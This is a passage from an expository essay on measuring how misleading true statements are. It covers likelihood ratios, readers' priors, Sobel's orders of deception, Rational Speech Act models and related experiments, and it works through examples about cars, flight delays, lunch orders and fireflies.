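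It does matter that you chose which cup to lift. Suppose instead that you point to the first cup, and the performer, who knows where the ball is, lifts an empty cup from the other two, choosing at random if both are empty. This is the Monty Hall problem. The performer lifts the third cup with probability 1/2 if the ball is under the first, 1 if it is under the second and 0 if it is under the third. If the ball is under the first cup, r is 2 for the second cup and 0 for the third. Seeing the same empty cup now misleads anyone who thought the ball more likely to be under the second cup than the third.

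In the signalling examples, females of an imaginary species signal their type to males, who then choose a place to mate. In the two-type example, land-dwelling females send a certain signal with probability 3/4 and amphibious females with probability 3/8. When an amphibious female sends it, every male's odds on the truth halve. If a male initially gave the truth a probability of 0.50, that probability falls to 0.33, and if he gave it 0.90, it falls to 0.82.

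Fallis and Lewis argue that this signal misleads but is not necessarily deceptive, because the female may send it by accident. It gives her a payoff of 4, while another signal, which leaves the male's beliefs unchanged, would give her 12. This difference in payoffs does depend on the prior. If the male initially assigns "land-dwelling" a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.50, the misleading signal raises it only to 0.59. He then prefers the beach, and she gets 12 from either signal.

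The three-type example adds females who live only in water. Land-dwelling females send the signal with probability 7/9, amphibious females with probability 2/9 and aquatic females never. When an amphibious female sends it, a male who starts with equal probabilities falls from 0.33 to 0.22 on the truth. Fallis and Lewis take care to show that his new beliefs are less accurate on every measure that formal epistemologists have proposed. But a verdict can hold on every measure and still depend on the prior. Here the weighted average of r, minus 1, is

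2.5 × P(land-dwelling) − P(aquatic),

so the signal informs any male who thought "aquatic" more than 2.5 times as likely as "land-dwelling". With a prior of 0.1 for land-dwelling, 0.3 for amphibious and 0.6 for aquatic, the probability of the truth rises from 0.30 to 0.46. (Fallis and Lewis have since changed their minds about mimicry: *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.)

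### Claims that cover several states

So far each rival to the truth has been a single state. Many ordinary claims cover several: "the car is not average" is true if the car is good and also if it is bad. The likelihood of the engine sentence under this claim is

[0.9 × P(good) + 0.1 × P(bad)] / [P(good) + P(bad)],

which is why it came out at 0.79 for the optimist and 0.21 for the pessimist. Other readers could have any value from 0.1 to 0.9. Compared with the likelihood of 0.5 for "average", that gives a ratio anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, so no single ratio is right for every reader.

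A claim of this kind can still move every unsure reader in the same direction on a coarser question, whatever their priors. Suppose the car is average and a buyer wants to know only whether it is good. The true answer, "not good", covers average and bad, so the likelihood of the engine sentence is between 0.1 and 0.5 under "not good", compared with 0.9 under "good". The sentence therefore makes the true answer less probable for every unsure buyer. This includes the pessimist, whose probability for "not good" falls from 0.90 to 0.70 even as he becomes more accurate about the exact grade. If the question is instead whether the car is bad, the sentence makes the true answer, "not bad", more probable for every unsure buyer. A measurer who can't find out the prior may therefore still be able to tell whether the sentence misleads on a coarser question, provided that is the question readers had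 in mind.

Philosophers and statisticians have argued over the same difficulty in debating the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that evidence supports one hypothesis over an incompatible one exactly when the evidence is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Likelihoodists, such as the statistician Richard Royall, hold that a scientist should report only these ratios and leave readers to combine them with their own priors. Reporting r for each state, instead of a single D, would divide the work in the same way. However, likelihoodists want objective ratios, whereas r depends on what the reader expects the speaker to say.

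The usual objection is that the law then compares only fully specified hypotheses, which give every result a definite probability, such as "This coin lands heads 65% of the time." It can't assess "This coin lands heads more than 65% of the time", because the probability of a result depends on how much weight each value above 65% receives, and likelihoodists consider such weights too subjective to use. Much of what people want to know has this second form. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (Zhang, 2009) proposes a generalised law, derived from axioms, to cover it.

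No general rule for measuring misleadingness can give such claims a prior-free ratio that also matches how readers update. For instance, a rule could judge "not average" by whichever of its states fits the utterance best. The engine sentence would then favour "not average" over "average" by 1.8 to 1 for every reader, but the pessimist's probability for "not average" falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Such a rule may be a reasonable measure of evidence, but it does not describe how that buyer's beliefs change.

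Mayo (2014), in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, regards the restriction to fully specified hypotheses as artificial, but her main objection is that the law makes it too easy to find a rival hypothesis that fits. She discusses an example of Royall's in which someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. A trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds would produce that card every time and a normal deck once in 52, so the card favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would favour a matching trick deck just as strongly. Royall accepts this and says that the evidence is real but too weak to overcome most people's prior belief in a normal deck. Mayo replies that this leaves all the criticism to people's own opinions, when a theory of evidence ought to help them resist their biases. In the comments, Michael Lew defends the law by insisting that the hypotheses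 belong to the same statistical model.

The example also shows a weakness in verdicts based on only two states. If the deck is normal and the only alternative on the measurer's list is the deck of 52 aces of diamonds, r is 52, and a fair draw misleads every reader. If the list also includes the other 51 trick decks, r is 0 for each of them. A reader who suspects all 52 trick decks equally then gets an average r of exactly 1, so the card is neutral for that reader. Only a reader who suspects the ace-of-diamonds deck more than the average trick deck moves away from the truth. The measurer should therefore list the states before looking at the utterance and include every state that readers might take seriously, because leaving a state off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero.

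## Comparing two utterances without choosing a prior

A speaker who knows that a car is average can say several true things about it, and someone judging the speaker may want to know which is more misleading. Scores under a single prior are unreliable here, because a wrong prior can reverse the ranking of two utterances as well as the verdict on either one.

The assistant could also say either of two other true sentences about the average car. The garage sentence is "owners often take it to a garage". Buyers expect it most from a bad car, and its likelihoods are 0.3 for a good car, 0.5 for an average car and 0.9 for a bad car. The full sentence is "the engine lasts but the gearbox often fails". This mixed report suits an average car best, and its likelihoods are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the same order.

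| Sentence | r (good, average, bad) | Optimist's D | Neutral reader's D | Pessimist's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 1.8, 1, 0.2 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Garage | 0.6, 1, 1.8 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Full | 0.33, 1, 0.33 | −0.91 | −0.85 | −0.91 |

The engine sentence is the most misleading of the three for the optimist, and the garage sentence is the most misleading for the pessimist. The full sentence is the least misleading for all three buyers, but this comparison doesn't cover buyers with other priors.

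### A ranking that holds for every reader

Suppose utterances A and B both have nonzero probability in the true state. Then A's r is at least as high as B's in every state if and only if, for every prior, the truth is no more probable after A than after B.

The proof uses the fact that D rises with the prior-weighted average of r. The reader starts from the same prior either way, so the utterance with the higher D leaves the truth less probable. If A's r is at least as high as B's in every state, its average is at least as high under every prior. If A's r is instead lower than B's in some false state s, then A has the lower average for a reader who divides all belief equally between s and the truth, so A leaves that reader with more probability on the truth.

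The earlier test for a single utterance is the special case in which B is equally likely in every state. Milgrom's proof of his theorem about good news also uses readers who consider only two states possible. He calls two signals equivalent if the ratio of their likelihoods is the same in every state, because they then give the same posterior from any prior. Likewise, if the assistant mentioned the gearbox a tenth as often for every kind of car, the full sentence would have the same r and place in the ranking.

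The garage sentence has a higher r than the full sentence in both false states (0.6 and 1.8, against 0.33), so it is more misleading for every reader with any doubt. Whether it misleads at all still depends on the prior, since it informs the optimist but misleads the pessimist. We can therefore know which of two sentences is more misleading without knowing whether that sentence actually misleads a given reader.

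The likelihoods also limit how much worse it can be. The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of two averages, and that ratio must lie between the smallest and largest of the ratios for the individual states. For the garage and full sentences, these are 1.8 for good, 1 for average and 5.4 for bad. The garage sentence therefore scores between 0 and 2.43 bits higher than the full one, whatever the reader believed.

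The theorem doesn't rank the engine sentence against the full one, because its r is higher for good and lower for bad. The difference between their averages is

1.47 × P(good) − 0.13 × P(bad),

so the engine sentence does better only for readers who think "bad" more than 11 times as likely as "good". A buyer with the prior (0.02, 0.30, 0.68) is one of them. The full sentence raises this buyer's probability for "average" to 0.56, and the engine sentence raises it to 0.64. Someone who has almost ruled out a good car mainly needs evidence against a bad one. The engine sentence divides the odds of bad against average by five, and the full sentence divides them by only three.

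The engine and garage sentences are also unranked, but the split is much more even. The engine sentence is more misleading for anyone who thinks "good" is more than 4/3 times as likely as "bad".

### Orders based on harm

D treats one belief as worse than another if it gives the truth less probability. Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, a talk that extends his earlier work, sets out a family of other comparisons and links each to a class of decision-makers. Under a given comparison, one belief is worse than another exactly when nobody in the class does better by acting on the first instead of the second and somebody does worse.

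| Order | The belief after A is worse than the belief after B when | Decision-makers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | B's belief lies on the straight line from A's belief to certainty of the truth | Everyone |
| Constrained | A gives the truth less probability and gives no false state less | People who can bet on a state or take a sure payment |
| Proportional | The truth's odds are no better after A against any false state, and worse against at least one | People with one right choice in each state, who get nothing for a wrong one |
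| Kullback–Leibler | A gives the truth less probability | People who split a stake across the states and value their winnings logarithmically |
| Most-likely-state ("zenith") | The truth is the most probable state after B, but not after A | People who win the same prize for naming the true state, whichever it is |

The Kullback–Leibler order ranks utterances by their D scores. It is named after a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. D also has a practical meaning in betting. If a gambler splits a stake across the states in proportion to their probabilities, each bit by which an utterance misleads halves the payout.

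Each of the first four orders includes all the rankings of the one above it and adds more. As the orders rank more pairs, the class of people harmed shrinks, so we can say less about who is worse off.

The most-likely-state order is not part of this sequence. For the buyer with the prior (0.30, 0.35, 0.35), the engine sentence was slightly informative, so it counts as an improvement in the Kullback–Leibler order. But "average" was tied for most likely before the sentence, and the sentence raises "good" to 0.56, so a buyer asked to name the grade will now get it wrong.

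The slides of the talk state these results without proofs. UC Irvine's abstract for a Sobel talk with almost the same title, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, describes the same programme. Sobel's 2020 paper gives the arguments for the strong and proportional orders, taking some care over cases in which the decision-maker is indifferent between two actions. He calls proportional deception simply "deception" and worries that it may count too much as deceptive, since any belief short of certainty has a wide range of better ones. Strong deception may count too little, since three beliefs seldom lie on one line when there are three or more states.

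### Which orders survive an unknown prior

Proportional deception is the condition in the comparison theorem. An utterance multiplies the odds of each false state against the truth by a factor r. The reader's prior odds are the same for A and B, so they cancel, and the comparison requires only that A's r be at least as high as B's for every false state. Therefore, if the proportional order holds for one reader who has ruled nothing out, it holds for all such readers.

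By contrast, the Kullback–Leibler order ranks every pair of utterances when the prior is known, apart from ties. If the ranking has to hold for every prior, then by the theorem, it reduces to the proportional order.

The most-likely-state order can't hold for every prior, because a reader who is nearly certain of the truth will still think it the most likely state after either sentence. A weaker version requires only that whenever the truth is the most likely state after A, it is also the most likely after B. This holds for every prior exactly when A's r is at least as high as B's in every state. If B's r were higher in some state s, a reader could have prior odds on the truth against s that lay between the two values of r, and give the other states almost no probability. For that reader, the truth would be the most likely state after A but not after B.

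The strong order, like the proportional one, depends only on the likelihoods. B's belief lies on the line from A's belief to the truth exactly when A's r divided by B's is the same number, above 1, in every false state. For the garage and full sentences the quotients are 1.8 and 5.4, so the garage sentence is not more strongly deceptive for anyone who gives all three grades some probability. The earlier remark that owners have strong feelings about the car is more strongly deceptive than the full sentence, because its r of 3 is nine times the full sentence's in both false states. Nobody would do better hearing the remark instead of the full sentence, whatever their prior and whatever they had to decide.

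The constrained order depends on the prior. Compared with the full sentence, the garage sentence leaves the optimist with more probability on both false grades. It leaves the neutral reader with more on "bad" (0.53 against 0.20) but slightly less on "good" (0.18 against 0.20). If the constrained order must hold for every prior, it becomes the strong order. This is because, if the quotient differed between false states, a reader who began almost certain of the one where it is highest would end up with less probability on another false state after A than after B.

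The five orders reduce to two. One ranks A as worse when its r is at least as high in every state, and the other also requires it to be higher by the same factor in every false state. The difference matters to some buyers. Suppose the neutral reader is offered a deal that gains $8,100 if the car is good and loses $1,900 if it isn't. The deal looks worthwhile if the reader's probability of "good" is above 0.19. After the full sentence that probability is 0.20, so the reader takes the deal and loses money. After the garage sentence it is 0.18, so the reader declines. The garage sentence leaves every unsure reader with less probability on the truth than the full sentence does, yet this reader is better off hearing it.

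### When the decision is known

Sobel concludes that the right definition of deception depends on what the receiver has to decide. He distinguishes deciding whether to buy, which product to buy and how much to buy, and discusses cases brought by US regulators. Kellogg's advertised that children who ate its cereal were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The Federal Trade Commission argued that the claim was misleading though not literally false, since half the children in the study showed no increase. Parents had to decide whether to buy the cereal, or how much. Machinima paid video makers to feature the Xbox console and asked them not to reveal the payments. Viewers had to decide which console to buy.

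Sobel compares how deceptive two beliefs are for a buyer deciding whether to accept an offer. If the true state is acceptable, the more deceptive belief is the one that gives the acceptable states less probability. If the true state is not acceptable, it is the one that gives them more. In the car example, this test ranks the pair that D could not rank, but the order is reversed between two kinds of buyer.

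The first buyer wants only a good car. The engine sentence is at least 1.8 times as likely if the car is good as in either other state, so it multiplies the odds on "good" by at least 1.8. The full sentence is never more likely if the car is good than in either other state, so it can't raise those odds. The engine sentence is therefore worse for this buyer under every prior.

The second buyer will take any car that isn't bad. The engine sentence multiplies the odds on "bad" by at most 1/5, and the full sentence multiplies them by at least 1/3. Since the car is average, and so acceptable to this buyer, the engine sentence is better under every prior because it leaves the odds on "bad" lower. When we can't find out what buyers believed, it may be easier to learn what they were trying to decide, and for some pairs of utterances that is enough to rank them.

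The order of the states matters in decisions about how much to buy. Sobel's order for these decisions, monotone deception, adds nothing to the strong order when the truth is in the middle of the scale. If the car is bad, however, a belief is more deceptive when it shifts probability towards higher grades, and this shift happens under every prior only if the likelihoods satisfy Milgrom's condition. The engine sentence is 4.5 times as likely as the full sentence for a good car, 0.83 times as likely for an average one and 0.5 times as likely for a bad one. These ratios rise with quality, so the engine sentence about a bad car is more deceptive than the full sentence for every buyer who has some doubt and is choosing how much to spend.

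### Leaving pairs unranked

Many pairs of utterances still cannot be ranked without choosing a prior. The economist Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* that reasoning about a choice doesn't have to find the best option. It can properly end with a maximal option, meaning one that is not judged worse than any other available. Of the three sentences, the garage sentence is not maximal, because the full sentence is better for every reader. The engine and full sentences are both maximal, and neither is best.

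A pair of utterances may be unranked for two reasons. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, sets out Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, where someone has not yet compared two options, and assertive incompleteness, where someone denies that they can be compared. If the audience is one buyer whose prior the measurer doesn't know, the engine and full sentences are unranked only until someone asks the buyer. If the audience includes people on both sides of the 11-to-1 line, a survey will confirm that the two sentences rank differently for different people, and a single order would hide that disagreement.

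An unranked pair is also not a tie. Suppose the assistant rewords the full sentence so that its r falls from 0.33 to 0.3 in both false states. The new version is better than the old one for every reader, so if the old one had tied with the engine sentence, the new one would beat it. But the pair remains unranked, because the engine sentence's r for "bad" is still lower, at 0.2.

One argument for a complete ranking is that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, as Sen (1997) observed in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. The assistant has to say something, and knowing that two sentences are both maximal gives it no reason to prefer either. Another argument is that the prior-free order treats very different cases alike. Only a reader with an extreme view of the car would do better with the engine sentence than the full one, while ordinary readers disagree about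 the engine and garage sentences.

Anyone who sets penalties for deception also needs a number for how misleading a report is. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender who wants the receiver to have a high estimate of some value. The sender pays a lying cost, based on the squared gap between the report and what the language prescribes, and a deception cost, based on the squared gap between the receiver's estimate and the sender's own. The language is imperfect, so even the prescribed report contains noise. Raising the lying cost reduces exaggeration but makes reports less informative, because senders pass on more of the noise. Raising the deception cost has the opposite effects. The most efficient policies that come close to full revelation combine a high deception cost with some tolerance for lying. A partial order couldn't support this analysis, because the sender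 must weigh each unit of deception against the other costs and benefits.

The number depends on assumptions that the prior-free order avoids. Bertomeu and Cheynel's receiver has a known prior, and only the receiver's estimate affects the deception cost. With the car grades scored 0, 1 and 2 as before, the optimist's estimate is 1.21 after the garage sentence and 1.31 after the full one. The true score is 1, so the garage sentence has about half the deception cost, even though it leaves the truth less probable for every unsure reader. It lowers the optimist's estimate, which was too high, by making the optimist take seriously the possibility that the car is bad.

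Economists face a similar limit when ranking sources of information. In *Entropy and the Value of Information for Investors*, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano consider investors who fear ruin and can buy information before they invest. One source dominates another if an investor who would buy the second at some price would also buy the first at that price. Given a prior, this ranks every pair of sources by how much each reduces the entropy (the average uncertainty) of the investor's beliefs. The ranking does not depend on these investors' wealth or preferences, but the paper also shows that no ranking based on similar premises is independent of the prior.

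Their result concerns whole sources of information, bought before anyone knows what they will reveal, but the engine sentence and the full sentence show the problem for single utterances. Any complete ranking must put one above the other or rank them equal, and each option is wrong for some readers. Anyone who wants a complete ranking must therefore pick a prior or decide how to combine the scores of readers who disagree.

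## When the likelihoods depend on the prior too

Verdicts and rankings that hold for every prior treat r as fixed. The optimist and the pessimist disagreed about the car, but they assigned the same likelihoods to the engine sentence, so the same values of r applied to both. Real readers may not agree on the likelihoods, because a speaker who wants to get a message across chooses words to suit what the audience already believes, and readers who know this will expect different words depending on their own beliefs. If the likelihoods change with the reader's prior, r will usually change too, and then no single set of values applies to every reader.

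### A reader who thinks about the speaker

Frank and Goodman's (2012) rational speech act model is a common way to calculate likelihoods for a pragmatic reader, who asks why the speaker chose one utterance over another. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model's three layers.

- The literal listener, like Sobel's credulous receiver, rules out the states in which the utterance is false and rescales the rest.
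- The speaker knows the true state s and wants the literal listener to give it a high probability. The chance of choosing utterance u is proportional to exp(λ × [ln L0(s | u) − cost of u]), where L0(s | u) is the literal listener's probability for s after hearing u. The number λ is the speaker's rationality: the higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best utterance.
- The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule, using the speaker's chances of choosing u in each state as the likelihoods.

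The prior enters the third layer through Bayes' rule, as usual. It also enters the first layer, where it affects the speaker's choice of utterance and therefore the likelihoods.

Suppose a passenger asks a clerk whether the morning's flights were delayed. The clerk can say that none, some or all of them were. All of them were delayed, and the clerk says "some flights were delayed", which is literally true. We set λ to 1 and ignore utterance costs, so the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability the literal listener would give to the truth after hearing it. A hopeful passenger and a gloomy one both start with a probability of 1/2 that no flight was delayed, but they divide the other 1/2 differently between "some but not all" and "all".

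| | Hopeful passenger | Gloomy passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (none, some but not all, all) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.05, 0.45 |
| Literal listener's probability for "all" after "some" | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 |
| Likelihood of "some" if all were late | 0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 1/6 | 0.9/(0.9 + 1) = 0.47 |
| Likelihood of "some" if some but not all were late | 1 | 1 |
| r for "some but not all" | 6 | 2.11 |
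| Pragmatic listener's probability for "all" | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| D in bits | +1.32 | −0.85 |

The 1 in each denominator is the literal listener's probability for "all" after hearing "all". The sentence misleads the hopeful passenger, whose probability for the truth falls from 0.10 to 0.04, and informs the gloomy one, whose probability rises from 0.45 to 0.81.

Scontras and colleagues separate the effect of the prior from that of pragmatic reasoning by comparing the listener's beliefs under the literal and pragmatic interpretations. D scores add up, so we can make the same comparison in bits. The literal content rules out "none" and doubles both passengers' probability for "all", which scores −1 bit. Both then reason that the clerk could have said "all" and didn't. This adds 2.32 bits for the hopeful passenger, but only 0.15 for the gloomy one, for whom "some" would have conveyed "all" almost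 as well as "all" itself.

The two verdicts would differ even if r had stayed at 6, because the gloomy passenger's probability for "all" would still have risen, to 0.60. The change in r matters more for an undecided passenger with the prior (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Reusing the hopeful passenger's r of 6 would give the wrong verdict here, because this passenger's probability for the truth would fall from 0.30 to 0.20. The model gives this passenger an r of 2.67, which raises the probability to 0.36.

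In this example,

r(some but not all) = 2 + P(some but not all) / P(all),

so the ratio differs between passengers but is always above 2. Anyone who already knows that at least one flight was late will therefore lose confidence in the truth, whatever else they expected. A ratio that varies with the prior can still support a prior-free verdict, as long as it stays on the same side of 1.

### Whose beliefs does the speaker have in mind?

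The calculation assumes that the clerk knows what each passenger expects. The likelihoods depend on what the passenger thinks the clerk assumes about the audience, which can differ from the passenger's own prior. An announcement to a whole departure hall can't suit every passenger's expectations. If everyone in the hall thinks the announcer has the hopeful passenger's prior in mind, r is 6 for all of them, and the earlier theorems apply. The announcement then leaves the undecided passenger worse informed, though the same words from a friend who knew what that passenger expected would have left them better informed.

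A simpler way to fix the likelihoods is to give the literal listener a flat prior, with equal probability for every state, as Scontras and colleagues do in most of their examples. The pragmatic listener keeps their own prior, but r is now 3 for every passenger. So r no longer depends on the passenger's prior, but it still depends on how the measurer divides up the states. With ten flights and a separate state for each number of late ones, r rises to 11. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, make the same point about a story in which someone throws 15 marbles into a lake. If we know that some sank, a flat prior makes the probability that all sank 1/15 if the question is how many sank, but 1/2 if the question is whether all sank.

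### One utterance, two states, two verdicts

The prior can't change the verdict when the likelihoods are fixed and there are only two states, but Cremers and colleagues show that it can in the basic rational speech act model. Suppose we know that Alex bought a sandwich for lunch but not whether she also bought soup. When asked what she ordered, she can say "the sandwich", "the sandwich and the soup" or "only the sandwich". We give these answers costs of 0, 0.5 and 1 and set λ to 3, as Cremers and colleagues do in one illustration.

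Suppose Alex bought both and says "the sandwich". A reader who gave the soup a probability of 0.50 lowers it to 0.33, but one who started at 0.80 raises it to 0.95. The effect reverses at a prior of about 0.62. In general, the sentence makes the soup more probable when the natural logarithm of the prior odds on soup exceeds the extra cost of "only the sandwich" over "the sandwich and the soup".

This happens because a speaker who expects the audience to assume soup has a strong reason to say "only the sandwich" if they bought no soup. The short answer, "the sandwich", would leave the literal listener believing they had. If they did buy soup, the short answer works nearly as well as the long one and takes less effort to say. The reader therefore comes to expect "the sandwich" more from someone who bought both, and r for "sandwich only" falls from about 2 to about 0.2.

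If someone is asked for Alex's whole order and answers "the sandwich", few people would take that as a hint that she also bought soup. Cremers and colleagues tested whether anyone does, in a preregistered experiment with two online surveys. Participants read that Alex could buy a lunch deal of sandwich and soup, at one of eight prices from $12, which made the soup free, to $19, which saved only a dollar. They used a slider to rate how likely she was to have bought soup if she had bought the sandwich. In the production survey, which recruited 237 people, participants then learned what she had ordered and typed what they thought she would say. In the comprehension survey, which recruited 239, they read her answer and rated again how likely the soup was.

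The prior affected the choice of words. When Alex had bought only the sandwich, participants who had thought soup more likely were somewhat more inclined to say explicitly that she had bought none (p = 0.026). But when she had bought both, none of the 72 participants answered "the sandwich". In the comprehension survey, only 15 of 147 people who read "the sandwich" gave the soup a higher probability than before, and most of them had first given it a low one. The model predicts such increases at high priors, so these look more like mistakes in using the slider. The experiment therefore supports the idea that likelihoods vary with the prior, but not the reversal of the verdict.

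Readers' probabilities for soup after "the sandwich" rose with their priors, with a slope of 0.49, so a prior ten points higher went with a posterior about five points higher. Bayes' rule with fixed likelihoods also makes the posterior rise with the prior, so this alone doesn't show that the likelihoods varied. But it does show that readers misjudged speakers. If people who buy both never say just "the sandwich", a reader who knows this should put the chance of soup near zero whatever their prior. Likelihoods taken from records of how people talk may therefore differ from the ones readers use, and D should be calculated from the readers' own expectations, even when they are mistaken.

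Cremers and colleagues then fitted nine versions of the model to both surveys and compared them by AIC, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The basic model came last, at 659, and two others tied for first at 492.

One of these is the "wonky world" model of Degen and colleagues, in which a reader who hears something odd suspects that the speaker is assuming an unusual situation and partly replaces their own prior with a flat one. The best fit put a weight of 0.86 on the flat prior. Cremers and colleagues object that such a reader isn't really Bayesian, because the prior in the calculation is not the one the participant reported. A version that kept the reported prior for the order itself scored 561.

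The other is a "supervaluationist" model, in which "the sandwich" can have its literal meaning or mean "only the sandwich". A speaker who wants to convey the whole order avoids any sentence that is false on at least one of these meanings, while a speaker who cares only about the sandwich need not. The reader doesn't know which kind of speaker this is. This model did better when Cremers and colleagues required the two longer answers to have equal costs, which is reasonable because participants' versions averaged 35.7 and 35.8 characters. It scored 514, against 591 for the wonky-world model and 674 for the basic one.

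In the supervaluationist model, "the sandwich" lowers the probability of soup for every reader who is unsure, though how much depends on the reader's prior. So if Alex bought both, her answer misleads all of these readers. In the basic model, whether the same answer misleads a reader depends on that reader's prior.

### Readers who expect a sales pitch

A reader's expectations also depend on what they think the speaker wants. The speaker in the basic model wants the reader to know the truth, but a seller wants to make a sale. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) model a speaker who also wants the reader to assign a high probability to a preferred conclusion. A number β sets how much this second goal counts. A reader who expects such a speaker may believe a conclusion less after seeing weak evidence for it, because a speaker trying to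 persuade them would have used stronger evidence if they had it.

One test of this used a game called the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may reveal one. One contestant wins money if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". If the contestant who wants "longer" picks a stick at random, a 6-inch stick is slight evidence for "longer". But if that contestant shows the longest stick, a 6-inch stick means that the other four are 6 inches or less, which is strong evidence for "shorter".

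The 723 participants in the analysis first predicted which stick from an example set each contestant would show, and then acted as the judge. They rated the contestant's claim on a scale where 50 is neutral. When the first stick was weak, only an inch from the midpoint, the 67% who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence gave the claim an average rating of 34.7, compared with 50.1 among the others. An earlier sample of 708 people showed the same pattern.

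The difference between the groups is better evidence than the comparison of models. The best version of the persuasion model scored −16.4 on a measure where lower is better, and the best rival without social reasoning scored −13.3, with standard errors of about 9. But participants formed their own expectations about the contestants, so Barnett and colleagues can't rule out that some other difference between the groups affected both answers.

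Suppose a car buyer thinks the assistant may be a promoter who always picks the most flattering true thing to say. A promoter selling a good car has more flattering things to mention than the engine. Suppose the probability that a promoter says the engine sentence is 0.3 for a good car, 0.9 for an average one and 0.2 for a bad one, whereas buyers expect 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 from an impartial assistant. The table gives the misleadingness score D for two of the earlier buyers under each view of the assistant.

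| True state | Optimist, impartial assistant | Optimist, promoter | Pessimist, impartial assistant | Pessimist, promoter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.36 | +0.65 | −1.58 | +0.49 |
| Average | +0.49 | −0.94 | −0.74 | −1.10 |
| Bad | +2.81 | +1.23 | +1.58 | +1.07 |

With an impartial assistant, the sentence about a good car informed every buyer, whatever they believed about cars. Now it misleads both the optimist and the pessimist, who take the faint praise as a sign that the car is nothing special. When the car is average, the sentence used to mislead the optimist but now informs them.

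Beliefs about the speaker therefore belong in the prior, with each combination of car and assistant treated as a separate state that has its own fixed likelihood. A buyer's likelihood for an average car is then an average of 0.5 and 0.9, weighted by the buyer's probabilities for the two kinds of assistant. If a buyer gives the promoter a probability of at least 0.4, regardless of the car, the engine sentence about an average car can't mislead that buyer, whatever they believed about the car beforehand. A survey that asked buyers only about cars couldn't identify these buyers.

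### Same evidence, opposite conclusions

Jern and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond motives. Alice and Bob see an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, and Bob thinks Jones is. Reasoning correctly from these beliefs, Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player and Bob concludes that Jones is. The likelihood ratio in favor of Smith being stronger is above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob, even though they saw the same position.

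They offer a similar explanation of a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Suppose Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 but thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that most experts agree with her. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Both assume that a study finds the truth with probability 0.9 if the experts are right and 0.5 if they are wrong.

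The probability of one study on each side is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. Alice associates deterrence with mistaken experts, so the mixed results raise her probability of deterrence from 0.80 to 0.88. They lower Bob's from 0.20 to 0.12. If the death penalty does deter crime, r for "no deterrence" is 0.56 for Alice and 1.79 for Bob, even though they agree about how studies work.

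As with "the car is not average", the ratio varies because "deterrence" covers more than one state. If we list the four combinations of deterrence and expert opinion separately, Alice and Bob have the same likelihood for each. Jern and colleagues prove more generally that two readers who agree on how the variables are related can't move in opposite directions if everything they disagree about affects the evidence only through the hypothesis. They can move in opposite directions when something else, such as expert opinion, affects the evidence directly. In simulations with random probabilities, two readers moved further apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the set-up.

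People follow this reasoning only in part. In an experiment with 417 participants, Jern and colleagues showed people how common four diseases were and then gave them two conflicting test results. In the version that asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain of their first diagnosis in the condition where the model predicted they would, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, the most common response in the same condition was to become less certain. A Bayesian reader is therefore only an approximation of a real one, and it is risky for a measure to depend on its fine details.

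Dorst points out a limit to such explanations in *Rational Polarization*. On standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization that people can predict is irrational, even if their background beliefs differ. If Alice could tell in advance that reading the next studies would make her more confident, she should be more confident already. Mixed results can make her and Bob disagree more, but neither can rationally expect new evidence to strengthen their view on average.

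### Fireflies that know about fakes

The example of a predatory firefly that imitates a mating flash shows how learning about speakers changes the judgment of how misleading a signal is. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives a fictional version with numbers. A male approaching a patch of forest assigns probability 1/3 to a mate being there, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. Every mate flashes, and he sees no flash when nothing is there.

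Consider a predator that flashes at two males who have the same prior about the forest and differ only in their likelihoods. The first male has never met a fake, so his probability for "predator" falls to 0, and D is infinite. The second expects every predator to flash, so his probability for "predator" doubles to 1/3, and D is −1 bit.

A male who knows exactly how often predators fake the signal can still be misled if they rarely do. If he expects a predator to flash with probability f, his probability for "predator" after a flash is f/(2 + f), which is more than 1/6 only if f is above 0.4. If one predator in ten imitates the flash, his probability falls to about 0.05, and the flash misleads him by 1.81 bits. Fallis and Lewis reach their verdict for a population at equilibrium, where the flash leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged.

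Commenters on the post object that the flash also raises the male's probability for "mate", from 1/3 to 2/3 if he expects every predator to flash, and that this is what draws him in. We can allow for this by scoring the coarser question of whether there is a mate. The true answer is "no", and the male's probability for it falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so D is +1 bit. D is positive for every unsure male who thinks the patch might be empty, however often he expects fakes, because a flash is certain if there is a mate and less than certain if there isn't.

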